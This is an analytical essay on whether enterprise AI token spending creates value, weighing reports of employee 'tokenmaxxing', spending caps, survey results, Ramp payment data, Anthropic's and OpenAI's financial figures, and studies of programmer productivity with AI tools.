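Gergely's conversations with engineers give the best account of how individual employees tokenmaxxed. A Microsoft engineer, new to the company and worried about job security, admitted to asking an AI model questions that the documentation already answered, which took ten times as long as reading it. The engineer also had the model prototype features nobody intended to build, then threw the results away. The engineer did this to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI", not to top Microsoft's leaderboard.

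Salesforce, which sells business software, gave its engineers a tracker that showed the minimum they were expected to spend, at one point $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, both AI coding tools. Engineers could also look up what any colleague had spent. Some checked their peers' usage and aimed slightly above the average, and some asked the tools for whole projects unrelated to their jobs.

Engineers at Meta told Gergely that colleagues at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work, and that careless AI-written code seemed to have caused some outages. If so, some of Meta's tokens had negative value. One engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra usage anyway, as training data for its next coding model, but based this only on the company's incentives.

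Employees can feel this pressure even without an official target. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Amazon had told employees token use wouldn't count in their performance reviews, but several still believed managers were watching it. The article cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

Shopify, the e-commerce company, had a token leaderboard before any of these and seems to have avoided the worst of it. Its head of engineering asked the heaviest users what they were working on. When someone's spending spiked, the company automatically cut off their access until they confirmed the spike was deliberate. It later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition.

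Karp's sentence is literally true of tokens like the Microsoft engineer's. But the company's management created the reason to buy them, so they are poor evidence about what the labs' models can do for a customer that wants to get work done. We also can't tell from a handful of anonymous engineers how much of any company's bill was spent on such tokens.

The most dramatic story of waste is also the most weakly sourced. In May an unnamed consultant told Axios that an unnamed client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit employees' use of Claude. Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* reports this in one sentence and cites no documents or second source. By July the story was being told about Amazon. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘You just hired a million bad employees’*, wrote that Amazon had "famously disclosed" a $500 million loss in a single month, although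 Axios had named no company and mentioned no disclosure.

The amount is also hard to believe. Axios' *CEOs go bargain hunting for AI* reported that Anthropic was then on pace for about $47 billion in annual revenue, which is roughly $3.9 billion a month. The client alone would have accounted for about 13% of that monthly revenue. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Meta, which used trillions of tokens, brought in only 3% to 5% of Anthropic's revenue.

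### What customers told SemiAnalysis

SemiAnalysis published that estimate in *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) on 30 June, the day before Karp's interview. It had spoken to more than 50 customers over Slack, by phone and at an AI conference run by the data company Databricks. This was a convenience sample, and people who attend such a conference are probably keener on AI than most. SemiAnalysis also expected the AI labs' revenue to keep growing fast, and it sells investors a model that forecasts that revenue.

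Most of the companies had set a hard cap on what employees could spend. The table gives the limits that Huang and colleagues report, with Uber's from Bloomberg for comparison.

| Company | Monthly limit per employee |
|---|---|
| Large US aerospace and defence manufacturer | $250 |
| Large pharmaceutical company | $500 |
| Travel-technology company | $200 for most staff, up to tens of thousands for some |
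| Cybersecurity company | $800 for juniors, $1,600 to $4,000 for seniors, as guidance |
| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 |
| Uber | $1,500 for each coding tool |

Some companies had also discouraged or blocked the use of more expensive models. The travel company, which spends a little under $10 million a year on AI for 1,500 employees, made Claude Sonnet the default in place of the more expensive Opus, though anyone can still choose Opus. The aerospace manufacturer turned off Opus 4.8. When it first set its $250 limit, some heavy users used up a month's allowance in four days, but the managers worried that bigger budgets would lead people to automate tasks like writing emails.

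At many of the organisations, most employees never came near their token limit. Those who did found ways round it, for instance by drafting ideas in the Microsoft chatbot included in their company's subscription and saving the metered tokens for Claude or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An American airline had no standard allowance and instead budgeted tokens for each project based on the revenue it expected the project to bring in, which requires someone to explain what the tokens are for.

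Huang and colleagues conclude that the Uber and Meta stories were "a result of poor incentives and lax oversight", and that both companies had worthwhile uses for the tokens. Gergely's interviews support the point about incentives and oversight. They also show that the bad incentives were more widespread than SemiAnalysis suggests. SemiAnalysis says it didn't find them at other organisations, but Gergely found them at Microsoft and Salesforce.

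There is less evidence of worthwhile uses. A recruiter at Amazon said AI had halved a hiring process that used to take six to nine months, and an employee of a data company said a week's work now took a few hours. Both were estimating the effect on their own jobs. The caps suggest that many companies don't know what the tokens are worth. Different kinds of work explain some of the spread between $250 and $2,000, but Huang and colleagues found no figure that companies were converging on and called setting a cap "pick a number".

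Few businesses spend enough on tokens to be livid about it. SemiAnalysis notes that the median business in Ramp's data was spending $136 a year per employee, against almost $90,000 at the 99th percentile. Many large, technology-minded companies were spending well under $2,000. Karp deals with large enterprises, so the median business doesn't represent his customers, but serious anger over token bills is probably concentrated among a small number of very heavy users.

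### What buyers planned to do

Surveys reach companies that journalists wouldn't contact, though most of the recent ones covered buyers' costs and plans but not their satisfaction. The most useful is Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), because the polling firm ran it three weeks after Karp's interview and reported results for large companies separately. Morning Consult surveyed 3,003 American managers and executives with a say in business decisions, including 500 at companies with at least 5,000 employees and 500 at companies with 1,000 to 4,999.

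At the largest companies, 64% of respondents said their organisation was likely to spend more with its current AI providers over the next 12 months, as did 84% at companies in the next size band down. Livid customers don't usually plan to spend more. Yet 36% of respondents at the largest companies also thought they might replace a main AI platform within the year, and 45% expected to move more work to open-source or self-hosted models. These answers are compatible because most of these companies use several platforms and can drop one while spending more on the rest.

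Among the largest companies that had changed their AI arrangements in the past year, only 22% gave lower total cost as a major reason, compared with 49% for better quality and 48% for security, privacy or control of data. So Karp may have been more accurate about customers' fears for their data than about tokens.

However, Morning Consult asked about AI platforms in general. Microsoft's Copilot was the most common, approved or in use at 73% of the largest companies, compared with 44% for ChatGPT Enterprise and 20% for Claude. Some of those planning to spend more with their current providers may not have dealt directly with OpenAI or Anthropic.

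In March, before Karp's complaint, Enterprise Technology Research surveyed about 500 respondents about individual labs. It found that 56% used OpenAI's models and planned to keep using them, down from 62% the previous September. The figure for Claude had risen from 21% to 48% in a year, according to SaaStr, which took the numbers from the Wall Street Journal. Because these are percentages of everyone surveyed, they don't show how many existing customers wanted to leave. Still, Claude's figure probably wouldn't have more than doubled in a year if nearly everyone who tried it had ended up angry.

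Two surveys paid for by companies with something to sell found much more concern about cost. EY, a consultancy that advises businesses on AI, commissioned an online poll of 534 senior American executives in April and May. EY's *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026) reports that 82% of those whose organisations were investing in AI said the organisation was concerned about token use and its cost. Among those using tools that consume tokens, 98% said the costs had made them reconsider their approach, but more were thinking of expanding their use of AI (37%) than of reducing it (15%).

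The second survey has a similar problem. Wakefield Research questioned 1,500 IT leaders around the world in September for Cloudera, which sells software for managing data and running AI on it. Kelly (2026), in *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*, reported that 89% had scaled back their AI plans or had to redesign them because of token costs. Redesigning a plan could just mean sending the same work to a cheaper model, so we can't tell from the 89% how many did less with AI.

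Tredger (2026), *Rising token costs and governance force AI adoption strategy rethink*, gives the results for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where 85% of respondents had limited or redesigned their uses of AI because of rising token consumption. But when Wakefield asked about barriers, 75% cited governance, which includes getting approval for data sources and deciding who may see the output, and only 45% cited the cost of tokens and of running models.

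Buyers also planned to spend more in 2027. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026*, which covers 306 senior AI and IT executives in 38 countries, found AI budgets growing faster again after a cautious year. The same executives preferred predictable prices tied to value. Verdantix sells its findings to technology vendors, but it had no obvious reason to invent that preference.

### What the complaints are about

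The most common complaint is unpredictable bills. Neppalli Naga made this complaint, and The Information found many other firms struggling to forecast their costs after Anthropic began charging them by the token. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* that her clients' token costs had been doubling "almost every other month". She pointed out that a company spending $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers has a $4 million monthly bill that no manager had planned for. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* reports that most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that had gone over its limit.

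The complaint that companies pay top prices for easy work is nearly as common. Wang said that many users defaulted to Opus for everything, "including generating emails", and one chief technology officer told Axios that employees were using AI models to check the weather. Much of the testimony comes from people selling a cheaper alternative, such as Matan Grinberg, whose company Factory makes a router. But one buyer, Philippe Rambach, the chief AI officer of the electrical-equipment maker Schneider Electric, also told Nolan (2026), in *AI’s free-for-all era may be coming to an end*, that "quite often you can use relatively cheap models". The downgraded defaults that SemiAnalysis heard about also suggest that cheaper models are often good enough.

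Fewer customers complain publicly that they can't show a return. Macdonald is the clearest example. Rambach insists that Schneider must measure the cost of AI and include it in its business plans, which suggests that companies haven't always done so.

Very few customers say they got no benefit at all. The engineers who described wasting tokens were talking about particular uses. George Sivulka, founder of the AI company Hebbia, went further and wrote that "80% of tokens today do nothing", as Lichtenberg reports, but he was comparing tokens with idle employees and gave no measurements of either. Ali Ansari, who runs the model-training firm Micro1, told Axios that AI "only works for coding". If he were right, a company that had bought AI mainly for other work could fairly make Karp's claim, but one with thousands of programmers could not.

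Most of the evidence is about cost, especially bills that customers couldn't predict or could have reduced. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", even though he had a commercial incentive to play it down.

The private conversations that have become public were also about cost, and Karp could argue that executives are more candid in those. At an event the bank UBS held for AI companies in July, one executive said of token budgets that "every single customer conversation is about this". Another company at the event said its monthly spending on Anthropic had risen from $20,000 in December to nearly $1 million in July. It was setting up alerts and planned to keep some staff off the frontier models, but it told UBS, "we're not throttling back".

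### Why Karp hears so much anger

Karp may still be accurately reporting what he hears, because Palantir attracts companies that are unhappy with the labs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 large companies are livid with their AI lab. If 40 of those go to Palantir, along with 9 of the 900 that aren't livid, then 82% of the companies Karp meets will be livid, compared with 10% of all 1,000.

The conversations themselves add to the effect. An executive explaining to one supplier why the last one didn't work out will dwell on what went wrong, and has little reason to mention projects that went well. A company may also send the person whose project failed, while colleagues who are happy with Claude Code keep using it and never meet Karp.

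Karp's suggestion that people call a chief executive or two would avoid some of this if someone else chose the executives. Their names would have to come from the labs' lists of current and former customers, not from Palantir's.

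## What does continued spending show?

Karp's claim can be checked against payment records, which don't depend on which executives he meets. If tokens created no value, businesses should eventually stop buying them. Overall, they have bought more. OpenAI's revenue from businesses doubled in the quarter that began on the day of Karp's July interview, and Anthropic's total revenue grew by 47%.

A buyer who could stop but keeps paying presumably thinks the purchase is worth at least its price. If the buyer is right, even the last token was worth what it cost, and Karp is wrong about both gross value and return. But this follows only if buyers can judge what the tokens are worth, spend their own money and are free to stop. Much of the spending on AI fails at least one of these conditions.

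### Spending on Ramp

In Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?*, the company's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that "the leading indicator will be when businesses stop spending on AI". The share of Ramp's customers paying for AI had just slipped to 43.8% in September 2025. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that it had reached 56.8% by October 2026. Ramp changed its method in between, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

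Ramp also uses card and bill payments to track each firm's AI spending per employee. According to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the series covered more than 70,000 American businesses when it began. By the autumn it covered more than 85,000. The table shows the monthly figure for the median firm overall and for the median firm within each group of heavy spenders. The July figures first appeared in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. The September figures and the later figure for July come from SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), whose author runs a venture fund. The other later figures are calculated from the percentage changes that SaaStr and Kharazian report.

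| Month in 2026 | Top 1% of firms | Top 10% of firms | Median firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | $7,449 | $611 | $11.38 |
| July | $7,400, later $9,873 | $650 | $11.95 |
| August | $7,205, later about $8,570 | $740 | – |
| September | $9,568, later about $9,400 | $813 | $15.70, later $15.39 |
| October | $10,200 | $801 | $16.32 |

The August fall drew a lot of attention because the top 1% of firms account for about 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp initially reported a 9.7% drop for this group and suggested engineers' summer holidays and price cuts as possible reasons. Spending rebounded in September while prices kept falling, which fits the holiday explanation.

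The revisions are larger than most of the monthly changes. July's figure for the top 1% rose by a third as late transactions came in, and the August fall grew from 9.7% to 13%. Ramp warns that the group is small and its figures volatile. The October peak may therefore change too, although Ramp's measure of total AI spending also reached a new high that month.

That total grew by only 1.65% in October, while the average price of a token fell by 21%. If both figures covered the same purchases, businesses would have bought about 29% more tokens than in September. The figures don't cover exactly the same purchases, because total spending includes subscriptions, but spending on tokens alone also rose slightly, by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. Customers were using much more AI and paying about the same for it, which suggests they had not concluded it was useless.

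Businesses also don't seem to be leaving agents to run up the bill unattended. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use follows the working week. Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card transactions. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday's share would be a seventh, or 14%. So employees are usually at work when the tokens are used, but employees trying to climb a leaderboard would produce the same pattern.

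Ramp's customers aren't typical of American businesses, as they lean towards start-ups and technology firms. Сизов's *Витрати на штучний інтелект на одного працівника в провідних компаніях США впали* (2026) reports that 56% of Ramp's customers were paying for AI in August, when only 22% of businesses in a US Census Bureau survey reported using it. We would expect use to be more common than payment, since a business can use AI without paying for it. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's series leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software. It also finds that adoption varies more by industry than by size, and is highest among information companies and lowest among hotels and restaurants. Ramp also has a commercial interest in people noticing large AI bills, because it sells software for controlling them.

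The spending is also concentrated in engineering teams, which accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Their spending was below its summer high, while customer support's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. Kharazian describes the top 1% as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and says that heavy spending is failing to spread beyond those sectors. Continued payment is therefore mostly evidence about programming, and much weaker evidence of what tokens would be worth to a manufacturer or a hospital.

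### Anthropic's filing and OpenAI's figures

Ramp's data cover only its own customers, but Anthropic has had to publish accounts covering all of its sales. Anthropic filed an amended prospectus, *S-1/A-1*, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 2 November, before a planned sale of shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes its unaudited third-quarter figures. Revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier.

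At the end of September, more than 11,900 Anthropic customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. More than 1,900 of them had brought in over $1 million, and about 250 over $10 million. The 11,900 supplied 74% of the year's revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. The five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average, but none exceeded 10%. The top five's share had fallen to 21% by the third quarter, so the growth didn't come only from a few very large customers.

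Use is uneven inside companies as well. SaaStr, citing the filing, reports that people on Claude's enterprise plan who didn't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Claude Code users cost about 20 times as much.

Net revenue retention compares what a company's customers of a year ago pay now with what they paid then, counting those who have left as paying nothing. Anything above 100% means that the remaining customers have increased their spending by more than enough to replace the revenue lost from those who left. The filing puts Anthropic's figure at about 900%, so its customers from a year earlier were together paying nine times as much as they had then. If Anthropic calculates this on quarterly revenue from all its customers, those customers supplied nearly three-quarters of its third-quarter revenue, and most of the money came from buyers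 with at least a year's experience of the product.

Still, retention could be 900% even if most customers were unhappy. Suppose ten companies each paid $1 million last year. If nine leave and the tenth now pays $90 million, retention is 900%. The number of large customers and the falling share of the top five make anything so extreme unlikely, but retention measures dollars spent, not how many of the executives Karp was talking about were happy. Some of the increase may also reflect the move to metered billing in April.

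Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter, or $5.4 billion, down from 144%, or $6.8 billion, in the second. SaaStr attributes the slowdown mostly to price cuts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the filing puts the combined effect of price cuts and contractual discounts at about $600 million. Adding that back raises the third-quarter increase to $6 billion, which closes less than half of the gap with the second quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points to competition, arguing that users disliked several of Anthropic's models in this period, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Customers who switched to a rival for this reason evidently still wanted tokens.

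OpenAI's results support that explanation. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, up nearly 50% from the second, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Chief financial officer Sarah Friar told Yahoo Finance that business revenue had doubled in the quarter while consumer revenue grew 20%, and that each was now about half of the total (孙, 2026, *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*). That puts business revenue at roughly $5 billion, up from about $2.5 billion in the second quarter.

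These figures come from an interview and from leaks of a call with investors while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so they deserve less trust than a securities filing. They are consistent with each other, since doubling one part and adding 20% to the other produces almost exactly the total growth that The Information reported. But the two companies' revenues aren't directly comparable. 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts the full value of what cloud companies sell on its behalf, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

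### Few buyers have left for open-weight models

If large companies were as angry as Karp says, they would probably also be moving to models they can run themselves. Ramp can observe this only indirectly, through payments to model-serving platforms, which rent access to hundreds of models, many of them open-weight. In January, 4.5% of the businesses paying for AI used such a platform. The share rose to 5.8% in June and 6.4% in August, when platform users made up 3.6% of all businesses on Ramp.

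This measure can overcount or undercount the companies using open-weight models. The platforms also offer closed models, so some of their customers may not use open-weight ones at all. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers doesn't pay a platform, so it isn't counted. Companies can also buy products built on open-weight models. Sacra notes that the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

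The businesses on these platforms seem to be heavy AI users who are adding cheap models for the tasks that suit them, rather than leaving the labs. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic in June. Their median spending on AI was $248 per employee, about 23 times that of the median AI-paying business, and it had risen 21% in a month. Many of the large companies in Morning Consult's July survey expected to move more work to cheap models, so the shift may still be coming, but it had barely begun by August.

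### Why a company might pay for nothing

The median firm's spending is consistent with large benefits from AI, small ones or none. At $16.32 per employee, a firm with 100 staff spends about $1,600 a month, less than it would cost to employ someone to find out whether the money is well spent. Such a firm may keep a subscription for years because a few people like it, or because nobody has remembered to cancel it.

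Companies that spend heavily on tokens have more reason to check whether the tokens create value, but their employees may be using them because they were told to. At Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, leaderboards and minimum-spending targets gave employees a reason to use tokens regardless of what the tokens produced. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard after staff used throwaway tasks to climb it, and that an executive asked them not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI". When a company pushes AI use this way, an outsider can learn from its spending what its managers want, but very little about the work.

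The managers themselves may be buying out of fear. A chief executive who sees competitors spending heavily on AI may decide that wasting a few million dollars is safer than missing out. That can be sensible, just as fire insurance can be sensible for a building that never burns. But the spending then reflects what the executive thinks AI might do one day. It would continue for a while even if this year's tokens had achieved nothing, and payment records can't distinguish it from spending by satisfied customers.

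Budgets and contracts can also keep buyers spending after they have lost interest. A department with an annual AI budget has little reason to return what it hasn't spent. Anthropic has been encouraging large customers to sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments in exchange for cheaper tokens, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). So far these commitments explain little of its revenue. At the end of September, its customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than it had earned in the previous three months. About 79% of its revenue in the first nine months came from charges for usage, and Kahn notes that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Because most of Anthropic's customers could have stopped, their continued spending is better evidence that they still want the tokens.

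Payments by AI start-ups are the hardest to interpret. Suppose a start-up charges $60 a month for a coding assistant and uses $100 of Claude tokens a month to serve each customer, with its investors covering the other $40. Anthropic records $100 of revenue, but the customer has only shown that the output is worth at least $60 to them, and might cancel at $70. The tokens have value in this example, so Karp's literal claim is still false, but they may be worth less than they cost. Anthropic's revenue won't reflect that difference until the investors stop covering it.

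Nobody has published how much of the labs' revenue comes from such arrangements. Ramp's top 1% are mostly venture-backed, which suggests that the share could be substantial. Some of those firms will be reselling tokens and others will be using them to write their own software, but investors may be paying for the tokens either way. That possibility makes continued payment weaker evidence of value among the firms that spend the most. It matters less for the enterprises Karp had in mind, which mostly spend money they have earned.

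### Spending after a cap or a review

Spending that continues after someone has questioned it is better evidence of value than spending during a boom. In early 2026 many companies had no limits and little idea of their bills, so they may have paid only because no one had checked. By the summer, Uber and most of the companies SemiAnalysis spoke to had set caps. A finance director who approves more spending after seeing the bill and hearing the complaints has at least had a chance to refuse.

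How much this proves depends on how a company cuts its spending. In the earlier example, a company buys 100 batches of tokens at $1,000 each, of which 60 produce $3,000 of value each and 40 produce nothing. If it reviews each use and cancels the useless ones, it spends $60,000 and every remaining batch produces three times what it cost. If it instead reduces everyone's allowance by 40%, it may keep 36 useful batches and 24 useless ones. It still spends $60,000, but 40% of that buys nothing, and its return on investment is 80%, the same as before the cut.

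Many of the caps SemiAnalysis heard about were closer to the second kind, though even a crude cap encourages employees to save tokens for harder tasks. The American airline's project budgets are a stricter test, although people who propose projects have an incentive to promise a lot of revenue.

Uber's steady spending under its new controls is more convincing evidence of value than the same spending was before them. Across Ramp's customers, too, spending reached its October peak after companies had been imposing limits and steering staff to cheaper models for months. But the Ramp figures are totals, so growth at firms that had never reviewed their spending could hide large cuts at firms that had.

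Businesses have also shown that they can turn down a more expensive model. In its first month on sale, Claude Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the dollars they spent, according to Ramp, which concluded that the model's extra ability wasn't worth the extra price to most of them. Ramp's sample consists of firms that use its token-management product, and these firms are probably more careful buyers than average. Among them, at least, continued spending on Opus and Sonnet looks like a choice.

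### Are customers refusing to pay the "true cost"?

Karp also said in July that clients refuse to pay the true cost of the labs' models, and that the labs lose money as a result. If the labs were selling tokens below cost, strong sales would show only that customers will buy them at a subsidized price. A restaurant that sells $30 meals for $10 will be full every night, but nobody can tell from the queue how many diners would pay $30.

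Whether this describes the labs depends on which costs one counts. The cost of running a finished model for customers rises with every token. Training the next model is also expensive, but that cost doesn't depend on how many tokens customers buy today. A lab can make a healthy profit on each token it sells and still report a loss because it spends more than that profit on research.

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 make it possible to separate the two. The serving and research figures come from Kahn, and the operating loss comes from Rijo. The other costs are the remainder.

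| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Cost of serving tokens to customers | 2.4 |
| Research and development | 9.7 |
| Other operating costs | about 4.9 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 |

Customers paid nearly seven times what it cost to serve them. Subtracting that $2.4 billion cost from revenue leaves the 85% margin in Palazzolo's headline, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Customers' payments also covered the whole research budget, with more than $4 billion left over. Anthropic made a loss only after paying for everything else, such as sales and administration.

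Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs for research, but it must include other things, presumably researchers' pay, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a lower figure for all computing in the same period. The 85% margin may also be somewhat overstated. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies as revenue. If Anthropic records the cloud companies' share under another heading, the true cost of reaching those customers is above $2.4 billion. But even if all of the other operating costs were counted as costs of serving customers, customers would still have paid more than twice the cost.

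Karp's argument would have been much stronger a year earlier, when serving tokens left Anthropic almost no revenue for training. Kahn reports that the cost of serving tokens rose 135% over the year while revenue rose about 1,300%. Working backwards from those increases gives a serving cost of about $1 billion in the first half of 2025, when revenue was $1.2 billion.

In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. It blamed $5 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity booked years ahead, and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charge it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Of the quarter's $23.3 billion net loss, $21.9 billion came from revaluing notes and other financing as the company's value rose, which is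 unrelated to what customers pay.

Over the first nine months, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. It would have broken even if it had charged 4% more and sold the same amount. Its operations also brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in that period. So Anthropic's customers, at least, were paying nearly the whole cost of the business, including training.

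OpenAI is a better example for Karp. Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, more than its revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's judgement that the company "remains far off from profitability". To cover that loss through prices alone, OpenAI would have had to more than double them without losing any sales.

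But it isn't clear that business customers are responsible for the loss. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and fewer than one in ten pay. OpenAI also has to pay for serving the rest and for training, and the published figures don't show how much of the loss comes from each. Business customers could be paying well above the cost of their tokens while OpenAI loses money on everyone else. The loss fell from 150% to 109% of revenue in the same quarter that business sales doubled, which would be surprising if OpenAI lost heavily on every token it sold to companies.

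The accounts don't yet show whether a longer-term version of Karp's argument is right. Customers want each year's models to be better than the last, so over time they have to pay for training models as well as running them, and the bill is growing fast. Anthropic has commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year by the end of October. At that rate, Anthropic would have only about $10 billion left for salaries and everything else after meeting the year's commitments, so it needs customers to keep increasing their spending even as prices fall.

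Some customers on flat-rate plans used so much that they paid less than the cost of serving them. Willison paid $100 for $1,000 of monthly usage, which would have cost Anthropic roughly $150 to serve at its average margin, so the company may have been losing money on him. But the enterprises Karp was speaking for mostly paid by the token, at several times the cost of serving them.

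## Do workers with AI produce more?

Payment records show that businesses keep buying tokens, but not what their employees do with them. When AI saves a programmer an hour on a four-hour task, the employer gains only if the programmer spends that hour on other useful work, the extra work ends up in a product, and customers use or buy more of the product as a result. Researchers have measured the time saved and the extra work many times. They have occasionally measured whether that work ends up in a product, and in only a few places whether customers use or buy more.

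### Time saved on a programming task

Programming is the largest business use of AI and has the most evidence. In an early trial, freelancers with GitHub Copilot finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster than those without it, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In the trial, which ran between February and June 2025, sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

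The two results are compatible. The freelancers were starting a standard exercise from scratch, while METR's developers were working in large, mature codebases and had knowledge of them that the models of early 2025 lacked. METR's result applies to those tools, which are now old, rather than to today's.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, which would let them finish about 22% more tasks in the same hours. The new recruits took 4% less time. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

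METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. A trial that misses the people and tasks AI helps most will understate AI's effect, though nobody knows by how much.

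### Why workers' own estimates are weaker evidence

The developers in METR's first trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but their tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. Someone who has just done a task with AI hasn't done the same task without it, so their estimate of the time saved is partly a guess.

These guesses also vary widely with the question and who answers it. DX, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports that developers say they save an average of 3.9 hours a week, about a tenth of a working week. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent said they were working three times as fast. METR found its respondents mainly through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed replied.

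Even an accurate estimate of speed can exaggerate the benefit. Suppose a researcher uses a model to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten. If the researcher would never have spent ten hours on it, the model hasn't saved nine hours, and the dashboard may not be worth much. METR therefore also asked people how much more value they were producing, and the median answers fell to between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

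Those answers may still be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long as the work took with AI. These are a model's guesses rather than the staff's own, and they cover only the tasks that the staff chose to give to Claude.

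### More work done

Most studies of working programmers count pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review. Companies already record these, so researchers don't have to rely on programmers' memories.

The best randomised evidence is about an older kind of tool, an assistant that suggests how to complete a line or block of code. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments in which companies gave such an assistant to a random subset of 4,867 developers. Developers with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained most. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the true average increase could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

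Evidence on agents comes mainly from companies where employees chose how much to use them. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026. Those who took up Claude Code or the command-line version of Copilot merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted all four months. The engineers had already been using Copilot in their code editors for years, so the 24% is what agents added to the older tools.

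All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Still, their result is a reason to doubt that Microsoft's cancellation of Claude Code licences in May meant coding agents had produced nothing.

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks and compared each engineer's heaviest weeks of Copilot use with their weeks without it. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the heavy weeks for the same amount of coding time. Copilot may not have caused all of that increase, because engineers may have used it most in weeks when their work suited it. The gains tapered off at the highest levels of use, as one would expect if the last tokens are worth less than the average token.

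*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a single company and the closest to tokenmaxxing. It followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The company put no limit on tokens. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

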